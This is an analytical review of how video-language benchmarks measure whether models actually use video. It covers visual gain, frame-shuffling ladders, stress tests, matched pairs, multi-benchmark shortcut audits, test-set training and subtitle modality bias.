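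The sorting helps explain why a model's accuracy may barely change under shuffling. Suppose the order matters for a share t of the questions. If a model answers a share a of those correctly with ordered frames and a share c after shuffling, its total score falls by

t × (a − c)

Temporal questions make up 13.7% of Video-MME. A model that answers half of them correctly with the frames in order and a quarter after shuffling loses only 3.4 points of overall accuracy. A model that falls from all correct to a quarter loses about 10. Accuracy may therefore stay the same because few questions ask about order, even if the model uses it. The same caution applies to audits of many benchmarks that report the median accuracy models retain after shuffling.

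### Lee's ladder from a black screen to ordered video

Lee tested twenty models from ten architecture families. The open models ranged from 2 billion to 78 billion parameters. For each question q, Lee compared the answer given with the video to the answer given with black frames:

VDG(q) = 1[correct with video] − 1[correct with black frames]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the Visual Dependency Gap, or VDG, is +1, 0 or −1. Its average over a benchmark equals the visual gain. Scoring each question shows losses as well as gains. InternVL2-8B answered 159 of the 500 EgoSchema questions correctly only with the video and 18 correctly only with black frames, which gives a visual gain of (159 − 18)/500, or 28.2 points.

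Lee tested models on 600 Video-MME questions, 100 from each of six types, once with the video and once with black frames. On average, the three main models (Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-Video-7B and InternVL2-8B) answered 31% of the questions correctly only with the video, 30% correctly both times, 6% correctly only with black frames, and 32% incorrectly both times. In total, they answered about 37% correctly with black frames. Lee writes that 70% of the questions are answerable regardless of the visual input, but that figure includes those the models got wrong both times.

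For sixteen open models, Lee added two conditions between black frames and the ordered video, namely one frame repeated throughout and all sampled frames in random order. Each step adds one thing, and the steps sum to the visual gain:

visual gain = (one frame − black) + (shuffled − one frame) + (ordered − shuffled)

The table shows six of the sixteen models. An asterisk marks a model that Lee ran in a compressed 4-bit version to save memory.

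| Model | Black (%) | One frame (%) | Shuffled (%) | Ordered (%) | Gain from order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B* | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 | +5.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | +1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.2 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 58.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 | −0.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B* | 45.2 | 44.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0.0 |

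Twelve of the sixteen models improved most when they went from one frame to many shuffled frames. Seeing the right content mattered more than seeing it in order. Putting the frames in order added 2.3 points on average, and Lee concludes that no current architecture uses temporal order at the resolution tested.

That conclusion is too strong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered a net 47 more questions correctly when the frames were in order, which is unlikely to be noise. The average of 2.3 points is not far below the 3.4 points calculated above for a model that does use order on a benchmark that rarely requires it. In the discussion, Lee makes the more defensible claim that the findings concern the quality of the benchmarks, not the capability of the models.

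The sampling also limits the test. Lee took one frame every four seconds, up to 32 frames, so even the ordered version omits most brief movements. The last step of the ladder therefore measures how much a model gains from having widely spaced frames in order, not how much it gains from seeing motion.

Lee tried to rule out sparse sampling as an explanation by raising the sampling rate in stages from 0.5 to 24 frames per second on the 100 temporal-reasoning questions. Visual gain stayed roughly flat. However, Lee's published sampling code caps the number of frames at 32. If the cap applied here, a higher rate would have changed nothing for videos longer than about a minute. The test also compared video with black frames, so it didn't measure how much frame order contributes at higher rates.

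Lee's table of visual gain by question type lists gains of 25, 16 and 18 points on temporal reasoning for the three main models, but the text gives a range of 0 to 9. The table probably contains a copying error. Its temporal-reasoning row nearly duplicates the action-reasoning row above it, and the row's confidence intervals exclude zero, although the interval for temporal reasoning includes zero according to the caption. A breakdown in the supplement implies gains of −2, 8 and 9 points, which supports the text. By comparison, the three models gained between 38 and 46 points on questions about the attributes of people and things. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did gain more on temporal reasoning, at 22.5 and 26.0 points.

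Two of the compressed models gained nothing from the video. InternVL2.5-78B scored almost the same in all four conditions, and InternVL2-76B did worse with the video than with black frames. Lee, who suspects that compression damaged their visual processing, limits claims about model size to uncompressed models. An evaluator would also get nearly equal scores like InternVL2.5-78B's if the frames never reached the model, and so should check that they did before drawing conclusions about how the model uses video.

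Like visual gain, a change in accuracy under shuffling is a net figure, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. This offset can be large. When Lee heavily compressed the Video-MME videos, Qwen2-VL-7B went from right to wrong on 32 questions and from wrong to right on 27, so its number of correct answers fell by only five.

### Does higher accuracy mean more use of the video?

Lee's main claim is that a more accurate model does not necessarily rely more on the video. The evidence comes from the McNemar test, which compares two models on the same questions and counts only those that exactly one model answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of the counted questions.

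With the video, exactly one of InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 86 of 462 MVBench questions. InternVL2-8B was right on 58 of these and Qwen2-VL-7B on 28. Lee reports a p-value of 0.0003, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally accurate. A standard calculation from these counts gives about 0.001, which is still strong evidence of a difference. With black frames, the models' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). Lee calls this pattern a dissociation between accuracy and visual dependence.

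The pattern supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Let v be a model's accuracy with the video, b its accuracy with black frames and g its visual gain. Since v = b + g for each model,

v₁ − v₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (g₁ − g₂)

If two models tie on black frames, b₁ − b₂ is zero, and the model that is more accurate with the video leads entirely because its visual gain is larger. That is roughly what happened on MVBench, where InternVL2-8B led by 7.2 points with the video, of which 1.6 came from better guessing and 5.6 from a larger visual gain. A p-value of 0.53 means only that the test found no clear difference, not that the models tied exactly.

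Accuracy and visual gain would dissociate if models had similar accuracy but different gains, or if a less accurate model had a larger gain. One comparison on Video-MME comes closer to this. On 547 questions that both models answered, Qwen2-VL-7B got 64.4% right and InternVL2-8B got 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen2-VL-7B was clearly better with black frames, by 6.6 points, so InternVL2-8B gained more from the video. But the difference in gain was only about 2.5 points, and the full pattern appeared in only half of Lee's random resamplings of the questions. On EgoSchema, Lee found no dissociation.

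Across the twenty models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.9 between accuracy and visual gain, although Lee describes the two as weakly correlated. Part of this correlation arises because visual gain is calculated from accuracy, but the more accurate models generally did benefit more from the video.

Some models are exceptions, and they are the best reason to report both the score and the visual gain. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B scored almost the same, 51.4% and 51.3%, but their visual gains were 10.7 and 21.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the largest gains, 31.5 points, but it scored 23.7% with black frames, slightly below chance. Refusals may have lowered that blind score and so inflated the gain.

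### When the average hides the effect of order

In *RSVideo*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of ladder on 2,731 questions about drone and satellite videos. They tested one model, Qwen3.6-27B, after training it on similar questions with complete videos. Each question has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%. The table shows scores overall and for four of the seven question groups.

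| Questions | Text only (%) | One random frame (%) | Shuffled (%) | Ordered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.5 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 36.6 |
| Scene perception | 28.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Action perception | 22.8 | 27.0 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Change over space and time | 23.5 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 30.3 |
| Locating events in space and time | 23.3 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 35.7 |

Overall, putting the frames in the correct order added only 1.5 points. It added nothing on scene perception, where one frame was already enough to recognize a parking lot or a tennis court. On questions about actions, which include counting how often a person's action changes, correct order added 3.2 points, and using several frames instead of one added 5.5. On a benchmark made mostly of scene questions, the model would have appeared not to use frame order.

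The gains from order are still small, and some of them may not come from following events. The model had trained on ordered videos, so shuffled ones could have lowered its accuracy simply because they were unfamiliar. A model trained on both kinds would allow a cleaner comparison. Even with the complete video, the model got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong, so much of its performance remains unexplained.

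### Stress tests in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

On ordinary videos, the expected answer is usually correct. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) built five tests where the expected answer is wrong. In one, they rearranged the steps of cooking videos so that, for example, someone serves the food before cooking it, and then asked the model which action came first or last. In another, a supposed video expert makes a false statement about the video and asks the model whether it is true. The table shows results from four of the five tests, with the anomaly test split into two rows.

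| Task | Humans (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect inserted objects, color shifts and noise | 93.0 | 91.3 | 56.2 |
| Detect shuffling, cuts and mixed scenes | 97.0 | 30.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer questions about rearranged cooking steps | 94.9 | 69.1 | 16.0 |
| Reject a false claim about the video | 89.6 | 78.9 | 38.6 |
| Name one of six camera motions | 98 | 24 | 18 |

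In the first two rows, the evaluator asks the model to report what is wrong with the video. This avoids a weakness of ordinary shuffling tests, which infer from a stable score that the model ignores order. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported most visible oddities but missed most temporal disruptions. It may still have been able to detect them, since edited videos are full of cuts and a model may treat a missing segment as normal editing.

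The cooking test is stronger evidence because its answer depends directly on the order shown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 69.1% suggests that it often followed that order, although two-thirds of its errors matched the order a reader would expect from the text. The test also included blank videos, which the model correctly said were blank only 8.5% of the time.

The fifth test checks whether models can combine information from several frames. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame with four mostly black copies, each showing a different 19% of the picture in narrow vertical strips. People can combine the strips as the video plays, and their accuracy on one set of 196 questions fell only from 95% to 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% when it had to choose an answer, and from 74% to 8% when it could also decline to answer. Much of the second drop may therefore come from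 declined questions rather than wrong answers.

For the open models, this test may measure frame sampling more than understanding. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 53% to 6%, but it received only 64 frames per video. Frames spaced that far apart contain fragments of different moments, so the model may never have received the strips needed to complete any one picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 24 frames per second, so its result is more informative.

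Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish between visual information that a model never captures and information that it captures but overrides with its expectations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they could recover overridden information from the output of the vision encoder but not from the last layers of the language model. Better prompts or training of the language model might help with overridden information, but not with information the encoder never captured. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

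### Matched pairs

In all the tests so far, a model may do worse simply because the degraded video looks unusual. Matched pairs avoid this problem by using two normal-looking videos that differ in one respect. For instance, in a kitchen, a hand puts a cup down in one video and picks it up in the other. A model that relies only on the kitchen, the cup and the wording of the question has no basis for answering differently for the two videos. MVP and TimeBlind both use matched pairs.

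A model should get credit for a matched pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. Suppose the question has two options and a model always gives the same answer for both videos. It is right on exactly one video in every pair, so it scores 50% if each video counts separately but 0% if only complete pairs count. A model that guesses independently at random for each video gets both right 25% of the time, so pair scoring penalizes a fixed preference more than random guessing.

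Success on a pair proves that the model detected the difference between the videos, but not that it followed the action. If one video ends with a cup on the table and the other with the cup in someone's hand, the last frame is enough to tell them apart. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the test with single frames, or prevent it by designing the videos so that no single frame reveals the answer.

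*Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) takes the second approach. In its synthetic videos, one object moves left, right, up or down, and the model has to name the direction. The paper randomizes where each movement starts and ends, because a model could answer from the last frame if objects that move right always ended near the right edge. It also randomizes the order of the answer options, so that no letter always stands for the same direction. The objects are simple shapes or cutouts from photographs, on artificial or real backgrounds, so an evaluator can check whether a failure comes from the motion or from a cluttered scene.

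The camera-motion test from Sethuraman and colleagues extends the idea from pairs to sets of six videos. Software generates each set from one static scene, with the camera panning left or right, tilting up or down, or zooming in or out. Because the scene is the same in all six, a model can't infer the motion from its content. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24%, not far above the 17% or so expected from guessing among six options.

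### Videos whose content is visible only in motion

The most extreme design leaves no useful visual information in any single frame. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, 451 videos in which each frame looks like random black and white dots. In the videos that hide a word, the dots inside the letters move one way and the dots around them move the opposite way. Viewers can read the word while the video plays, but it disappears when they pause. Other videos hide the outline of an object or a moving scene.

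People identified the hidden content 98% of the time. All 29 models in the results scored 0%, whether they answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The newest were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

A score of 0% rules out shortcuts through single frames, but it doesn't show why the model failed. The videos average 334 frames in about seven seconds. A system that samples one frame per second would keep only about seven, and a person looking at seven stills of random dots would probably see nothing either. Upadhyay and colleagues blame both frame sampling, which loses information, and vision encoders that concentrate on individual frames. To separate these causes, an evaluator would have to supply consecutive frames at the full frame rate and confirm from the logs that the model received them.

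## Audits of many benchmarks under one protocol

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of tests on 115 video benchmarks. They first counted 605 benchmarks from the past five years, 342 of which had public data. From these they kept the English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound. They drew 300 questions from each, or took all of them if there were fewer.

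### Five levels of attack

Song and colleagues call their tests attacks. An attacker is a model or a simple program that chooses answers without the full video in its proper order. A benchmark "breaks" if an attacker scores close to a model that has the full video. Attackers receive more information at each level, and the last column shows how many benchmarks first broke at that level.

| Level | What the attackers receive | Benchmarks that break |
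|---|---|---|
| Option | The answer options | 17 |
| Text | The question and the options | 13 |
| Pool | Also other questions and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

At the option level, one attacker always picks the most common answer position, while another, Claude Opus 5, reads the options without the question. Claude can sometimes identify the right option from careless wording alone. In one question from ExAct, a benchmark about expert feedback on physical skills, the task is to choose the comment that fits the performance shown. The right option is the only one with "participant" instead of "player" and the only one without a reason for its advice. Claude chose correctly on 240 of the 300 ExAct questions.

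The text level is an ordinary blind test with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. At the pool level, attackers can also use the answers to other questions. For example, two TimeScope questions about different videos both ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, with the same six options and the same answer. A program that copies the answer to the most similar earlier question gets the second one right.

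At the frame level, Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the video's middle frame. Claude Opus 5 instead receives 32 captions in frame order. A smaller model wrote each caption from one frame, without seeing the question. In one NExT-QA item, the question is why a blade stopped moving, and the possible answers are a baby, a dead battery, a man, a lady or a girl. The captions mention a man with a drone but no baby, lady or girl, and Claude correctly chose the man.

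Captions helped attackers much more than single frames did. Among the 78 benchmarks with complete results at this level, captions came within five points of the full-video score on 23, and a single frame on eight. A break at the frame level therefore usually means that a written summary of the pictures, rather than a single picture, was enough.

### The rule, worked on one benchmark

Song and colleagues define the exploitability ε of a benchmark as the largest margin over chance that any attacker reaches. If acc(a) is the accuracy of attacker a and c is chance accuracy, then

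ε = max acc(a) − c

The set of attackers at each level includes those from the levels before it, so ε can only stay the same or grow. The benchmark breaks at the first level where

ε ≥ s* − c − δ

Here s* is the reference accuracy, usually that of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 ordered frames, and δ is a tolerance of five points. Chance accuracy cancels out, so the rule depends only on whether the best attacker so far comes within five points of the reference.

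CineTechBench, a benchmark about cinematography, has a chance accuracy of 25% and a reference accuracy of 60%. An attacker must therefore exceed chance by 60 − 25 − 5 = 30 points to break the benchmark.

| Attacker | Accuracy (%) | Margin over chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind reader | 40 | 15 |
| Reader of one frame | 50 | 25 |
| Reader of captions | 57 | 32 |

The attackers that used the options or other questions also stayed below 30 points, so the benchmark breaks at the frame level. But the benchmark has only 127 questions, and about two more mistakes by the caption reader would have put its score below the threshold.

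The example also shows a weakness of the rule. Claude Opus 5, the strongest attacker, read the captions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash provided the reference. Claude may have come close to the reference because it reasons better, even if the captions left out much of what the video shows. Visual gain avoids this problem because it compares a model with itself. When Song and colleagues repeated the count with Claude as the reference, the number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 48.

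A benchmark can also break because the reference accuracy is low, even if its questions reveal little. On VideoMathQA, chance accuracy is 45% and the reference was only 52%, so an attacker needed 47% to break the benchmark, which happened at the option level. When the model received 128 frames instead of 32, its accuracy rose to 67%, above the best blind score of 57%. This problem is especially likely with long videos. Accuracy rose by five points or more with additional frames on 18 of 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes.

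The counts depend on the tolerance too. With three points instead of five, 45 benchmarks survive every level, and with eight points only 19 do. The number that break before attackers receive any frames or captions rises from 33 at three points to 35 at five and 49 at eight. These figures are better for comparing groups of benchmarks than for judging a single benchmark near the threshold.

### What shuffling and repeated questions add

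To test whether models rely on frame order, Song and colleagues compared each model's score on shuffled frames with its score on ordered ones. Across 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they were given only a continuous tenth of the video.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on four-option questions, random guessing would preserve 42% of that score. A drop to 57.6% preserves 96% of the total score but 93% of the part above chance. The median is still high, but accuracy can stay nearly the same when few questions depend on order, as in the earlier calculation for Video-MME.

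The audit supports that explanation. Seven of the benchmarks that reached this level were presented in their papers as tests of temporal reasoning, and accuracy on six of them fell by at least a quarter under shuffling. On TVBench, shuffled accuracy was only 48% of the original, which puts it near chance. All 15 benchmarks that failed at the order level mainly test something other than temporal reasoning, such as perception or knowledge.

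Song and colleagues ran a second count that matched the attacks to what each benchmark is supposed to test. They ignored order attacks on benchmarks outside the temporal group and blind readers on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 53, and 29 benchmarks, down from 35, broke before any visual input was given. The second count is fairer to the designers, but the first is more useful for judging whether a high score proves that a model watched the video.

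Many benchmarks also contain less variety than their size suggests. In 63 of them, near-duplicates make up at least half of the questions. To measure variety, Song and colleagues took 200 questions from each benchmark and compared every pair by the similarity of their videos and their wording. They then calculated the Vendi score:

VS = exp(−Σ λₖ log λₖ)

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of questions. If all 200 questions were identical, one eigenvalue would be 1 and the rest 0, giving a score of 1. If no two questions were at all similar, every eigenvalue would be 1/200 and the score would be 200. The median benchmark scored 32. Similar questions are likely to produce similar mistakes, so the uncertainty in results on a benchmark may be larger than the usual formula for 300 independent questions gives.

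### Are newer benchmarks easier to guess?

Five of the 26 benchmarks released through 2024 (19%) broke before the attackers received any visual input, compared with 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). The option level broke a similar share of each group. The increase came from the text and pool levels, which broke one older benchmark and 17 newer ones.

The older group is small, so a gap as wide as 19% against 34% would appear roughly one time in five even if release date made no difference. The gap at the text and pool levels is less likely to be chance, since it would appear about one time in fourteen. The rise also isn't steady. The median margin of blind readers over chance was 14 points for benchmarks from 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026.

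Song and colleagues suggest that the cause is developers' increasing use of language models to write or revise questions and answers. Such questions may contain enough information to answer them, and the options may follow recurring patterns. This fits what both Zhang and colleagues and Sheikholeslami and colleagues suspected about the benchmarks they studied. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, since older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data.

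The audit doesn't test the suggestion directly. A direct test would have to compare benchmarks written by people with benchmarks written by language models, of similar subject and difficulty. Newer benchmarks may also have more questions about specialist knowledge, which would help blind readers no matter who wrote the questions.

### Training a blind model on the test

A blind test doesn't measure how well a model could learn to guess from patterns in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers look for these patterns before release by training a text-only model on their own test.

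The method uses cross-validation, so the model never trains on the questions that determine its score:

1. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without images or video.
3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the fifth.

Brown and colleagues applied this to Qwen2-7B. The scores below are the average probability the model gave to the right option, with partial credit for numerical answers that came close. VSI-Bench has questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, and Video-MME also uses video. The other three benchmarks use images.

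| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use templated questions whose answers are unevenly distributed. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. A model quickly learns to favor that answer when trained on the benchmark, but has no basis for favoring it beforehand. On MMMU, by contrast, training on the benchmark's text didn't help Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

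The comparison with MMStar is the best argument for the method. MMStar's designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the images. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would have looked equally safe from a blind test alone. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

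Even if the models on a leaderboard haven't trained on the test answers, they may have trained on similar questions. Brown and colleagues used the VSI-Bench templates to make 10,000 questions about other rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them with video. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the video and by 18.8 points when tested without it. Its visual gain, the gap between the two scores, therefore grew by only 1.6 points, although a leaderboard would have shown a large improvement in spatial understanding.

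They also tried to repair VSI-Bench by removing 54% of its questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so its visual gain rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4 on average, so shrinking the benchmark did not by itself cause the increase. On MMMU, by contrast, removing the questions that training had made easier changed the gain no more than random removal did.

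### How filtering changes the scores

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly removes its lucky guesses but keeps its unlucky ones. If the model then repeats its answers on the remaining questions, it scores 0%, well below chance. Removing questions at random doesn't reveal this side effect.

Other models do badly too if they tend to make the same guesses. Suppose that a blind model picks the same option as the filter model on a share r of the questions, and guesses at random on the rest. After the filter model's correct answers are gone, the other model's expected score is

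(1 − r) × c

With four options and r = 0.8, that is 5%. The figure is low because the filter has selected the questions on which the two models' shared habits lead to the wrong option, not because either model has become worse at guessing.

This happened in the set of 840 difficult questions, also called Video-Index, that Song and colleagues selected after their audit. They started with 381,614 multiple-choice questions and removed those that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, the options or one frame. They also removed questions that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames, whether shuffled or in order. These steps eliminated 76% of the distinct questions. In further selection, they favored the questions on which attackers did worst.

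Removing the questions that Qwen3-VL-2B answered from ordered frames discards those a small model can answer by watching, as well as those it can answer through shortcuts. The final set therefore measures how well a model handles difficult questions as much as whether it watched the video.

For the scores below, the models received up to 512 frames, sampled at one per second. The blind scores are averages over four orderings of the answer options.

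| | With video (%) | Blind (%) | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 12.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 14.2 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | 17.5 | 37.5 |

Random guessing would score 10% even if every question had ten options, so the open models' blind scores are well below chance. Qwen3-VL-8B scores lowest, as expected, because it was used as a filter. Song and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can be unfair to the model family used for it, and they exclude Qwen3-VL-8B when comparing Video-Index's model rankings with those of other benchmarks.

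For the same reason, a small gain from video on a heavily filtered set isn't enough to show that a model understood the video. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 8.1 points from the video but still scored only 9.5%. Its score would also have risen toward chance if the frames had merely disrupted its usual guesses and made it choose at random.

The result for Claude Opus 5 is much stronger evidence. Its blind score of 21.3% is close to the score expected from guessing among four or five options, and the video raised it by 35.5 points. Tools for inspecting the video added about 20 more points. Claude may have had an advantage, because Song and colleagues also used it to check the answers to the 3,000 hardest candidate questions against the frames. Questions on which it misread the video may have been more likely to be removed. But that would hardly explain a lead of more than 37 points over every open model.

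### Do models barely beat guessing on what remains?

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) filtered 14 benchmarks containing 24,416 questions. It used six tests with three models each, and flagged a question if all three models in any one test answered it correctly. After people reviewed some of the cases, 11,332 questions remained. Lim and colleagues conclude that 54% of the original questions can be solved without visual input or temporal context.

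| What the models received | Flagged questions | Flagged by this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 2,751 | 362 |
| Transcript of the sound | 1,685 | 301 |
| Captions | 6,703 | 1,308 |
| Middle frame | 5,882 | 847 |
| Shuffled frames | 8,280 | 1,758 |
| Frames that best match the text | 4,309 | 1,394 |

The headline result combines different weaknesses. The models answered only 11% of the questions from the question and options alone. Far more were listed because models could answer them from shuffled frames, captions or a single frame, all of which contain information from the video.

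Requiring three models to agree reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. With chance accuracy at 25.6%, three models that guessed independently would all be right on 1.7% of the questions in any one test, and on about 10% of the questions in at least one of six tests. Related models agree more often than that. In the last test, three similar image-matching models scored between 31% and 33%. After correction for guessing, those scores suggest that each model could solve about 8% to 10% of the questions. But all three were right on 17.6%, so many of their shared correct answers were probably coincidences.

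Lim and colleagues also report that 92.7% of the questions count as solvable if only one model has to answer correctly. That figure is almost no evidence about shortcuts, because 18 independent guesses at each question would include at least one right answer 99.5% of the time.

Annotators checked the 1,758 questions that only the shuffling test had flagged, and restored 804 because they required the frames in the right order. A model's success with shuffled frames was therefore a poor guide to whether a question needed temporal context. The model may have guessed, or worked out the order from what the frames showed.

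Most models did poorly on the questions that remained. GPT-4o scored 27.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.2%, InternVL-3.5 33.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B between 33.8% and 34.6%. Lim and colleagues say that leading models barely exceed random guessing, and take this as confirmation that the models struggle to reason about space and time.

Much of the drop follows from the choice of questions, because the filter separated easier questions from harder ones. With the full video, InternVL-3.5 answered between 67% and 84% of the flagged questions correctly, depending on the test, and 33.6% of the remaining ones. These figures imply an ordinary score of roughly 52% to 61% on the whole collection. Several of the models in the results, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were also used to filter the questions.

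The original chance accuracy of 25.6% is no longer a reliable baseline. Three models are more likely to agree by luck on a question with two options than on one with five, so the remaining questions probably have more options on average and a lower chance accuracy. Shared wrong guesses could lower a blind model's score further. A model that scores 30% with the video may therefore be getting more from it than a comparison with 25.6% suggests. Measuring how much more would require running the same model on these questions without the video.

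The claim also doesn't fit the strongest model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 46.7%, about 21 points above the original chance level. That model is from 2025, and Claude Opus 5 has since reached 56.8% on Video-Index, which is more aggressively filtered.

The best evidence in Video-Oasis of a real model weakness comes from a smaller experiment with Eagle2.5, an open model. On 1,060 of the remaining questions, Lim and colleagues replaced frames from the whole video with frames from the part that human annotators had marked as relevant. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8%. On 1,885 flagged questions, the same change raised it only from 78.0% to 80.8%. Many of the remaining questions could therefore be answered from the video, and part of the difficulty was giving the model the right frames.

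## Subtitles, speech and titles as substitutes for the picture

Subtitles, transcripts and titles contain facts about the particular video, whereas the wording of a question can only hint at an answer. In one clip from a television series, a woman is bleeding, and the subtitles include the words "stitch me up". A model that reads them can work out that she is bleeding without using any frames. Its answer is correct and specific to this clip, and a blind test with only the question and options might not reveal the problem, because it leaves out the subtitles.

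To find out what the pictures contributed, an evaluator has to keep the accompanying text and remove only the frames:

visual gain given the text = accuracy with frames and text − accuracy with text alone

A small result can mean that the text already contained the answer or that the model couldn't use the pictures.

### What people could answer from TVQA

Researchers have faced this problem since they began building benchmarks from films and television, such as MovieQA in 2016 and TVQA in 2018. TVQA has more than 150,000 questions about clips from six shows. *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, by Park, Jang and colleagues, reports that people answered 62.0% of its test questions correctly from the video alone, 73.0% from the subtitles alone and 89.4% from both. TVQA's designers concluded that the questions require both, but Park and colleagues suspected that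 many could be answered from either alone.

The three scores fit both views. Each question has five options, so correcting for lucky guesses gives v = 52% for video, s = 66% for subtitles and b = 87% for both. If people never lose an answer when they receive more information, the share of questions they can answer from either source alone is at least

v + s − b

or about 32%. The share that requires both is at most b − s, or about 20%, and could be zero. To narrow this down, researchers have to compare the answers question by question.

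### The modality importance score

Park and colleagues did this with the modality importance score, where a modality is a channel of information such as video or subtitles. A channel's score is the average accuracy over combinations that include it and at least one other channel, minus the average accuracy over combinations without it. With only two channels, the scores for one question are

MIS(video) = 1[correct with both] − 1[correct with subtitles only]

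MIS(subtitles) = 1[correct with both] − 1[correct with video only]

As in Lee's Visual Dependency Gap, each bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the video's score is the visual gain given the text, measured on a single question. These are the main patterns:

| Video only | Subtitles only | Both | MIS(video) | MIS(subtitles) | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 1 | needs both |
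| right | wrong | right | 1 | 0 | video-biased |
| wrong | right | right | 0 | 1 | subtitle-biased |
| right | right | right | 0 | 0 | either is enough |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | never answered |

A negative score means that adding the channel turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Park and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to sort questions from three benchmarks, TVQA, LifeQA and AVQA. LifeQA uses YouTube videos of everyday life. AVQA asks about sounds that objects make. For AVQA, a text label such as "civil defense siren" replaced the subtitles.

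| Benchmark | Needs both (%) | Video-biased (%) | Subtitle-biased (%) | Either is enough (%) | Never answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA | 2.1 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 35.1 | 7.0 |
| LifeQA | 2.4 | 33.6 | 19.9 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| AVQA | 0.6 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 78.5 | 4.0 |

Questions that need both channels are probably rare, but Park and colleagues' procedure may make them look rarer than they are. GPT-4 Turbo received at most ten images at a time, so they split longer clips into segments and accepted an answer if it was right for any segment. On a five-option question, random guessing on three segments would give at least one right answer 49% of the time. Some questions that need both channels may therefore have been counted as answerable from video alone.

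Park and colleagues also didn't test the questions with both channels removed. The "either is enough" group may therefore include questions that GPT-4 Turbo could guess from their wording, which makes AVQA's 78.5% especially hard to interpret.

Four annotators answered 197 of the TVQA questions to check GPT-4 Turbo's sorting. A question counted only if, with each input, the annotators all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly. On the questions that counted, their answers mostly matched the sorting, and no question needed both the video and the subtitles. But one lucky guess was enough to exclude a question that did need both.

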